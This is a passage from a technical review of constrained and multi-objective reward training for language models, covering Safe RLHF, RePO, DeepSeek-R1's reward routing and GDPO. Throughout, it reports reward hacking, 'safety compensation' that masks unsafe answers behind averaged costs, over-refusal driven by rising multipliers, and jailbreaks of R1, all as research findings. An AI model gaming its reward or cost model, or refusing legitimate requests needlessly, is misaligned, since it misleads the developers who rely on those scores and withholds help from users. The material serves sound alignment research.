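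The experiment also differs from training on helpfulness and safety. METEOR and intent both compare a reply with the same reference, so they are closer to the cross-checking that Amodei and colleagues described than to rewards that each cover a different goal. Helpfulness may not have a single proxy point, because the level at which more helpfulness becomes harmful could be much lower for dangerous requests than for harmless ones. A threshold on the average over all prompts can't vary with the type of request.

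Every version of the method also needs some access to the true objective. Fitting the surface used 20 evaluations in each of ten runs, or 200 in total, although its basic shape was the same with only five per run. Human ratings would be expensive to collect at this scale, and the developer could use the same ratings to retrain the reward model, as Meta did each week for Llama 2. The paper does not compare the two uses. The threshold search looks for the policy with the highest evaluation score, so a flaw in the evaluation could lead to a bad policy, just as a flaw in a reward does in ordinary training.

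### A learned reward model in place of the metrics

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO on a larger model, Alpaca-7B, with a learned reward. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels for three proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They used only one reward at a time, so the test provides no evidence about joint proxy points. To set the threshold, they trained several policies without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall, and used the most conservative value.

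The constraint held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to indicate when over-optimisation starts. Training was also unstable, and response length varied more erratically than under any other method they tested.

A likely reason is that many different policies have the same average proxy score. The runs used to find the threshold pass through that score once, as their scores rise. A constrained run stays at that score for a long time while its policy keeps changing, so it can drift to responses that none of the earlier runs produced. The objective of staying close to the starting model should limit this drift, but only if the balance between that objective and the constraint stabilises.

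Dai and colleagues also compared the proxy model's reliability on supported and unsupported responses. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token (a word or part of a word) that was very improbable given the reward model's training data. In one run, the proxy model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. In two repeats, the gaps were 9 and 16 points. A high score on a supported response may therefore be more trustworthy than a moderate score on an unsupported one, but a limit on the average score doesn't distinguish between them. Their method assigns a very low value to unsupported tokens and puts no limit on the score. In their experiments, both the proxy and gold scores kept rising, and the method reached the highest gold score.

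They compared ξ-PPO with their own method and changed how ξ-PPO bounds the multiplier, because the original version reacted too slowly in their shorter runs. That change could have caused some of the instability, but Moskovitz and colleagues had also seen oscillations with the original version.

### Why the multipliers can keep swinging

The oscillations occur because the policy and the multipliers are updated to move $L$ in opposite directions, each in response to the other's previous values. Under suitable conditions, theory guarantees that the average over all the updates approaches a solution, but the final policy may not be near one. For example, if the policy alternates between scores of 0.40 and 0.56, the average meets the target of 0.48, but no single version of the policy does.

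*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this guarantee is of little use for a large model because the model's parameters can't be averaged over training. The paper replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the constraint is violated. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds that the problem has a convenient mathematical structure when the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but not when the policy has to be a neural network.

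### Multipliers on larger models

Later work has used the Lagrangian method for other purposes. *HIPO* (2026) sets a minimum level of compliance with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and *LACONIC* (2026) uses a multiplier to limit response length.

*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used floors to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to turn questions into database queries. The main reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. The floors require the policy to pass each of five rule-based checks, such as whether the query runs and whether the response has the right format, at least 95% of the time. The checks lose weight once the policy passes them reliably, whereas with fixed weights a wrong answer that passes all five would earn the same credit for them throughout training.

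The models were 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate on three benchmarks than the team's reproduction of SQL-R1, a method with hand-designed rewards. They also beat SQL-R1's published scores in five of six comparisons. Chen and colleagues present their method as a remedy for reward hacking but did not measure hacking. They also did not train a model on the same six signals with fixed weights, so the gain could come from better signals. The main reward checks the query's result directly, so it is much less open to over-optimisation than a learned score.

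A broader comparison gives less reason for optimism. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine existing ways of combining rewards, including a Lagrangian method, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They show that after a small training step, the average of component $r_m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m,\,s)$$

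where $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is now the size of the policy's step. A component improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that component, and gets worse if they tend to score badly.

If $r_1$ has a multiplier $\mu$, so that $s=r_0+\mu r_1$, the formula's covariance for $r_1$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(r_1,r_0)+\mu\operatorname{Var}(r_1)$. With a covariance of −0.03 between the two rewards and a variance of 0.05, $r_1$ falls when the multiplier is below 0.6 and rises when it is above. But if nearly all of the policy's responses get the same score on $r_1$, the variance is close to zero, and even a large multiplier has little effect.

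On maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the results depended heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Lagrangian method improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, as did every other existing method that learned anything. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same training procedure, the Lagrangian method improved all three, and only the fixed weighted sum made one of them worse. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

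Lu and Jiang propose a controller that raises a component's weight when its covariance gets too low, which can happen before its average score has fallen far. Training with the controller ended at 43.5% accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 35.8% for the fixed weighted sum. Accuracy still finished 10 percentage points below its peak with the controller, and 15 points below with the fixed sum.

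## Can safety be a requirement instead of one term in a sum?

Moskovitz and colleagues put limits on automatic metrics for short conversational replies. The same Lagrangian method can limit harm by training the policy to maximise helpfulness while keeping its harmfulness below a threshold. Nobody then has to decide in advance how many points of helpfulness one point of safety is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

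### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 example instructions. Annotators checked each response against 14 kinds of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk of any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

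The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1.5 and a safe one −0.5. Adding 2 to both leaves the first term at 0.13 but raises the other two from 0.68 to 1.73 in total, because the safe response now has a positive cost.

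A response is therefore classed as unsafe if its cost is positive and safe if its cost is negative, and $\sigma(C)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that it is harmful. A cost of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a cost of −3 to 5%. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later checked the zero point against people's safety grades for responses from several models, including some unlike those in the training data. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the grading scale separates unsafe from safe.

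### From every response to the average

What Dai and colleagues wanted was a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le -d$$

The constraint threshold is $-d$, so a larger $d$ is stricter. Training maximises $R-\lambda C$ with the usual KL penalty. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the threshold and falls when it is below.

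The team ran the procedure three times, producing the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected new responses and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added the attack prompts that had worked. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Helpfulness rose as well. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points. As with Llama 2, fresh data and retrained scoring models probably explain part of the improvement over the three rounds.

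### Does the moving weight beat a fixed one?

Dai and colleagues also trained policies on $R-\nu C$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved the model on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in GPT-4's evaluation.

This result is a little surprising, because a constraint and a fixed weight lead to the same kind of optimum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) proves, for an idealised version of the problem, that the best policy under a limit on an average is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight. If training settles down, training with the constraint arrives at that weight. Safe RLHF may have won because the best weight lay between the ones the team tried, or because a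 weight that changes during training helps a neural network learn, and seven runs can't distinguish these explanations.

The developer also has to set the constraint's threshold by hand. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and changed the multiplier's starting value and step size between rounds. A threshold is still easier to interpret than an exchange rate, because the cost scale has a meaningful zero.

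### One preference or two

PKU-SafeRLHF is a public dataset with safety labels for 265,000 responses and 166,800 preference judgements. For the same pairs of responses, it records separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as a single preference that weighs the two together. Ji and colleagues used it to train three generations of Alpaca, and compared each trained model with the model it started from. They also trained on BeaverTails, an older dataset with separate preferences. The table gives win rates for helpfulness, then harmlessness.

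| Model | Single preference | Separate preferences | Separate preferences, older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% | 76.8%, 83.7% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% | 78.7%, 63.8% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% | 74.9%, 77.1% |

Win rates were higher with separate preferences in all six comparisons, although for Alpaca 1 the gain in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. But Ji and colleagues also changed the training method, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the single preferences and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so the gains could come from the labels, the constraint or both.

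The gain looks modest next to the last column. Safe RLHF on the older data had lower win rates than ordinary training on single preferences from the newer data, again in all six comparisons. Data quality seems to have mattered more than whether helpfulness and harm had separate scores.

### Safety compensation

A limit on average harm can be met even when some responses are unsafe. If nine responses each have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of +8, the mean is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 although one response in ten is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" because the safe responses offset the unsafe one.

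The policy can also meet the threshold by adding caution where there was no danger, while still giving a dangerous answer. Lowering the cost of each of the nine safe responses from −1 to −2 brings the mean down to −1.0 without changing the unsafe response. A limit on the average suited Moskovitz and colleagues' intent score, where it didn't matter which replies had the right intent, but with harm it matters a great deal which responses are over the limit.

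Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average didn't make it safer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also treats the average as a relaxation of the real goal, one that researchers accept to make training feasible.

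### Penalising each violation

Rectified Policy Optimization, or RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big]$$

minus the KL penalty. In the example above, the nine safe responses contribute zero and the unsafe one contributes 8, so the average penalty is $0.8\lambda$. Making the safe responses even safer leaves it unchanged, and only a lower cost for the unsafe response reduces it.

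The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows with the average violation and never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that, if $\lambda$ can grow without limit, this method is equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero. In practice they cap $\lambda$ to keep training manageable, so the reward for a sufficiently helpful response could still outweigh its penalty.

RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It reinforces safe responses for helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones for helpfulness minus weighted cost. This resembles Llama 2's gate, but in RePO's formula the penalty starts at zero and grows with the violation, so a slight change in cost can't produce a large jump in reward. RePO treats a response with a cost of −0.1 as entirely safe, even though the cost model gives it a 48% chance of being harmful.

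Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO learns directly from comparisons and trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The first two columns of results come from the Beaver cost model, which also guided RePO's training.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
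| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, untrained | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

"Untrained" here means before safety training. In the Safe RLHF rows, very safe responses offset many unsafe ones in the average. With Llama 3.2-3B, the average cost was nearly 7 points below zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of the responses unsafe. RePO cut that share to 8.5% and slightly raised the average helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowered.

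Peng and colleagues regard the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone. This interpretation is more convincing for Llama 3.2-3B, where they trained every method themselves, than for Alpaca-7B, where they appear to have used models the other teams released.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods that do more than limit the average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD compares whole distributions of costs instead of their means.

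### A limit on estimated harm

RePO comes close to satisfying its constraint according to the cost model, which scored 4% of Alpaca-7B's responses over the limit after training. GPT-4 rated 28% unsafe, but it judged responses to a partly different set of prompts and was already stricter than the cost model before training, by 20 percentage points. The 24-point gap after training is therefore only weak evidence that the policy exploited errors in the cost model.

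The gap for Safe RLHF on the same model was 39 points. The cost model rated Safe RLHF 10 points safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated it 8 points less safe. A developer who relied on the constraint would have picked the model that GPT-4 rated less safe.

The cost model makes mistakes. In the first round of Safe RLHF, it correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe, but in the second round its successor's accuracy was only 84.5%. By then the responses came from a policy that had already been through safety training, and some of the prompts came from deliberate attacks, so the remaining cases were probably harder to judge. Dai and colleagues' human evaluation, which doesn't depend on the cost model, is reassuring because people found only 2.45% of responses harmful. But some of the evaluation prompts came from the same rounds of attacks that supplied the training prompts.

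The constraint also depends on which prompts go into the average. Suppose half of the training prompts are harmless and the cost model scores their responses at −8, while the other half are dangerous and their responses score +2. The mean is −3, which meets the strict threshold that Dai and colleagues used in the later rounds, even though every answer to a dangerous prompt is scored as probably harmful. Adding harmless prompts therefore loosens the limit even if the threshold stays the same. With RePO, extra harmless prompts would dilute the average penalty but couldn't cancel it.

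Much of the later research relies on the released Beaver models, so any flaws in them may affect several papers. Peng and colleagues use them, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Beaver reward model and cost model to train Pythia-70m, a policy with only 70 million parameters.

### What theory promises about the final policy

Even if the cost model were perfect, the policy that emerges from training might not meet the limit, because plain multiplier updates can keep oscillating. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* offers a remedy in which both the policy and the multiplier respond to a prediction of the other's next move. For the multiplier, the practical version replaces the current violation $g_t$ with

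$$2g_t-g_{t-1}$$

If the average cost was 1.0 above the threshold at the last step and is 0.6 above it now, the update uses 0.2. The multiplier therefore grows more slowly while the violation is shrinking, before it can overshoot.

The paper proves that the final policy and multipliers approach the optimum at a geometric rate if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a starting model that gives every response some minimum probability, and at least one policy that meets all the constraints with some margin. For a neural network, the paper proves only that the final policy gets within some distance of the optimum, which depends on errors in the updates and on the minimum probability. That probability is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so the bound may not be informative for a real language model.

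In a toy problem with two possible responses, the standard method oscillated without settling, while the optimistic one converged. The team then trained Alpaca-7B with deliberately aggressive settings. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one Dai and colleagues had used, and the multiplier's step size was at least twelve times theirs. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard one on both goals. This is good evidence that it is stable under aggressive settings, but it doesn't show an advantage when the standard method is well tuned. The scores also came from the reward and cost models used in training.

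Latham and Moharrami study training from a fixed set of comparisons, with no new responses along the way. They prove that, with high probability, the final policy violates the true constraint by at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{LR}{T+1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the learned constraint score, $T$ is the number of multiplier updates, $R$ is an upper limit on the multiplier, and $L$ measures how strongly the average constraint score responds to the multiplier. More updates shrink only the second term. Shrinking the first requires more data, and halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. A more cautious version tightens the threshold by $\varepsilon$ in advance, so the policy meets the original limit whenever the error estimate holds.

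These results require true rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, data that cover all of those features, and exact averages over prompts and responses. A neural reward model trained in the usual way doesn't automatically meet these conditions. Latham and Moharrami state that the guarantee applies to an average and doesn't extend to individual prompts or responses, or to a different mix of prompts.

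### Helpfulness as the requirement

In their experiment, Latham and Moharrami instead maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has two existing responses for each prompt, and the policy only assigned a probability to each response.

The zero point of the helpfulness scores is arbitrary, so the team set the helpfulness floor by requiring the policy to close 70% of the gap between the starting policy's average helpfulness and the highest average possible with these responses. That put the floor at −0.647.

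| Learned score | Starting policy | Trained policy | Trained policy, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |

The policy almost reached the floor on the training prompts and exceeded it on the test prompts, while safety improved. However, both scores come from the learned reward models, and the policy only chose between two existing responses, so it could not write one that exploits their errors. The experiment also used a step size and an averaged multiplier that the main theorems don't cover.

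Swapping the constraint and the objective changes which goal the developer fixes and which one training keeps improving, but not the available trade-offs, since maximising $R_1+\lambda R_2$ is the same as maximising $R_2+R_1/\lambda$ once the KL penalty is rescaled. When safety is the constraint, training rewards only further gains in helpfulness once the policy meets the safety threshold. Training keeps raising the safety score if helpfulness is the constraint instead, so the policy is then more likely to exploit errors in the safety model than in the helpfulness model.

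With a floor on average helpfulness, a policy can make up for refusing dangerous prompts by being helpful on harmless ones, which is often what a developer wants. But if the policy can't reach the floor, the multiplier keeps rising and pushes it towards answering everything, including dangerous requests. If a limit on harm is out of reach, the rising multiplier instead pushes the policy towards refusing everything.

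## How are correctness checks mixed with preference and safety rewards in reasoning models?

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, learn mainly from verifiable rewards. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Developers also want these models to be pleasant to use and safe, so they may add learned scores for helpfulness and harm to the same run, though these scores are easier to dispute.

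Correctness checks can be mixed with preference and safety rewards in two ways. Under routing, the reward depends on the prompt, so a maths problem gets a correctness check and a request for a poem gets a helpfulness score. Meta's tags on some Llama 2 prompts were a form of routing. Under true combination, the same response gets several rewards. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did this when they added rule-based rewards to a helpfulness score.

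### The rewards behind DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1 and a forerunner called R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in long runs, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

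RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* likewise says that correctness checks on maths and code avoid the reward hacking problems of learned rewards. This is true only of what the checks cover. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and nothing in its reward discouraged this.

The team first trained R1 itself to imitate a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The model then imitated about 800,000 further examples and went through a second stage of reinforcement learning with a wider mix of rewards, shown in the next table.

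| Prompt | Main reward | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code, science, logic | Program check | Final answer or code |
| General, helpfulness set | Helpfulness reward model | Final response without the reasoning |
| General, safety set | Safety reward model | Final response and reasoning |

Two smaller rewards apply to all three kinds of prompt. One is the format reward, and the other is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. Guo and colleagues write the total as

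$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The team used correctness checks for reasoning prompts and reward models for general prompts, rather than summing all the rewards for every response. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its responses received only that set's reward. Each response therefore had one main reward, which was combined only with the format and language terms.

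Suppose the format reward is 1 or 0 and two responses to a maths problem both have the right format. A correct answer whose reasoning is half in the wrong language gets $1+1+0.5=2.5$, and a wrong answer entirely in the right language gets $0+1+1=2$. The language term adds at most 1, so it can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one here, but it favours the more readable of two correct answers. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter model in which this term kept the language consistent throughout training. Maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

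### What routing avoids and what it leaves out

With routing, no response gets both a correctness score and a safety score, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. The goals can still conflict, because training on one kind of prompt changes the same network that answers the others.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 66,000 general questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Responses to the helpfulness questions never get a safety score, however harmful they are. In the harmlessness set, a needless refusal isn't penalized for being unhelpful unless the safety model happens to give it a low score. Meta's tags had the same weakness.

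Guo and colleagues left the model's reasoning out of the helpfulness score to interfere with that reasoning as little as possible, but included it in the safety score to catch harmful content there. Yuan and colleagues' safe-completion reward for GPT-5 based both the helpfulness and safety scores on the final response alone.

The two reward models also learned from different kinds of labels. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared each pair of responses four times in randomised order. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred and rejected responses were similar in length overall, which addresses the length bias that Gao and colleagues described. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

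### Why the preference reward ran for only 400 steps

The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and included general prompts, with their learned rewards, only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues say that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. In one run plotted in the supplement, the helpfulness score rose over several hundred steps while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

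The decline in programming performance is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because training on chat may make a policy worse at programming even if its chat responses are improving. To tell which is happening, the team would have to compare the rising score with human ratings of the same responses. Stopping early is a reasonable precaution either way, and the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

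The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that preference rewards came in a later stage because they became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

The second stage improved chat far more than reasoning. R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and its ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. On both chat benchmarks, a version of GPT-4 compares the responses of two models. DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the helpfulness comparisons, so the reward model learned something close to what that benchmark measures. The figures also cover all 1,700 steps, of which only 400 used preference rewards.

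Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and warn that jailbreaks can still get it to produce plans for making explosives. They report that the model is much safer when used with a separate risk control system.

### What the closed laboratories leave out

DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine R1 for publication in *Nature*, which is rare for an AI company, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes that OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek wanted R1 to match. Yuan and colleagues later published the formula for GPT-5's safe-completion reward, but it has no term for a correct answer. The GPT-6 Astra system card's section on safe completions gives no formula.

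These documents therefore don't show how OpenAI divides its prompts between correctness and safety, or whether a coding response also gets a safety score. They also don't show how long training uses the learned rewards, which was one of the most important settings for R1.

### How GRPO scores a response

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

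$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one of four responses is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have −0.5. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

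This suits routing well because the formula rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, so a correctness check worth 0 or 1 can be used alongside a helpfulness score with an arbitrary scale. The influence of each main reward then depends largely on how many prompts use it.

When several rewards score one response, the usual approach is to add them and compute the advantage from the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this loses information. For example, with two yes-or-no rewards and two responses per group, one group might have totals of 0 and 1, and another 0 and 2. Subtracting the group's mean (0.5 or 1) and dividing by its standard deviation (0.71 or 1.41) gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, so the response that meets both goals gets the same advantage as the one that meets only one.

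This always happens with only two responses, because the formula keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points this out. Larger groups lose less information, so Liu and colleagues' example is an extreme case. R1's training used 16 responses per question.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, propose normalising each reward within the group first and adding the results afterwards. For reward $k$ with weight $w_k$, this gives

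$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Developers can also keep the plain sum and not divide by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does according to Liu and colleagues. The table compares the three methods without the batch step.

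| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO also helps when all the totals are equal, a case where GRPO gives no signal, but in their example GDPO gives no signal either if the rewards have equal weights. The first reward gives three responses 1, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0 and 1, so every total is 1. GDPO's advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, which add up to zero for each response.

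Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that under GRPO, if the other responses in the group stay fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, so it is the same for any mix of scores with the same total. This is appropriate if the total reflects how much each goal matters to the developer, but may be a fault if it doesn't.

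### How GDPO performed

In their first test, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools such as search functions. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It got the format right 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with improvements of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

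GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the reward scales may also explain it. When all the responses to a question are equally correct, only the format reward varies, and the division scales that difference up to match reward differences in other groups. Without the division, it stays small next to correctness differences of up to 6 points in other groups.

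The second test used maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered under both methods, faster under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline again and the longest responses became much longer. GDPO kept improving on both correctness and length until training ended at 500 steps.

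The next table gives results on AIME, one of the five maths benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

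GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, though all three models lost some accuracy as their answers got shorter. Across the five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO is too strong for accuracy.

Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because staying within the length limit was much easier than answering correctly. It worked better to gate the length reward, giving it only for correct answers. With this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's starting accuracy, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. Under GRPO with the same gate, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of responses were too long.

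For programming problems, the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, code from both methods passed nearly the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

A program could check every reward in these experiments. The experiments show that GDPO can balance such rewards better than a plain sum does, but they don't test what happens when one reward is a learned score that the policy can exploit.

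### Learned and checked rewards on one response

Later projects have used GDPO to combine program checks with graders or preference scores. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to turn digital music files into short, editable programs. To measure faithfulness, a checker runs the generated code and compares the notes with the original. A grader checks readability with 12 yes-or-no questions. If the code doesn't run, both rewards become a fixed penalty.

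A policy rewarded only for faithfulness can list every note one by one, which sounds right but is useless to anyone who wants to edit the result. The readability reward is meant to prevent this, so the recipe is a clear example of one reward covering what another leaves out. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reproduced the music more faithfully than leading commercial models, and its output was about as readable. However, one of the two readability measures was the rubric the policy had trained on.

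Ye and colleagues, at Apple, trained image-captioning models with three rewards that all depend on graders. The first, precision, is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to. The second, recall, is the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers. The third rewards clear, fluent language. A model could raise recall by writing too much or precision by writing too little, so the language reward falls to zero if the caption is much longer or shorter than the reference.

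The 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three main benchmarks. CapRL, an earlier model of the same size, scored higher on questions answered from its captions (82.6 versus 75.0) but much lower when a judge compared captions directly (−50.6 versus −3.8). CapRL's captions were also more than twice as long.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) comes closest to mixing preference and correctness rewards, although for image generation. It combines a learned preference score with a checklist for whether the image matches the request. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse, and training on both with GDPO improved both.

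### Separate normalisation changes the weights

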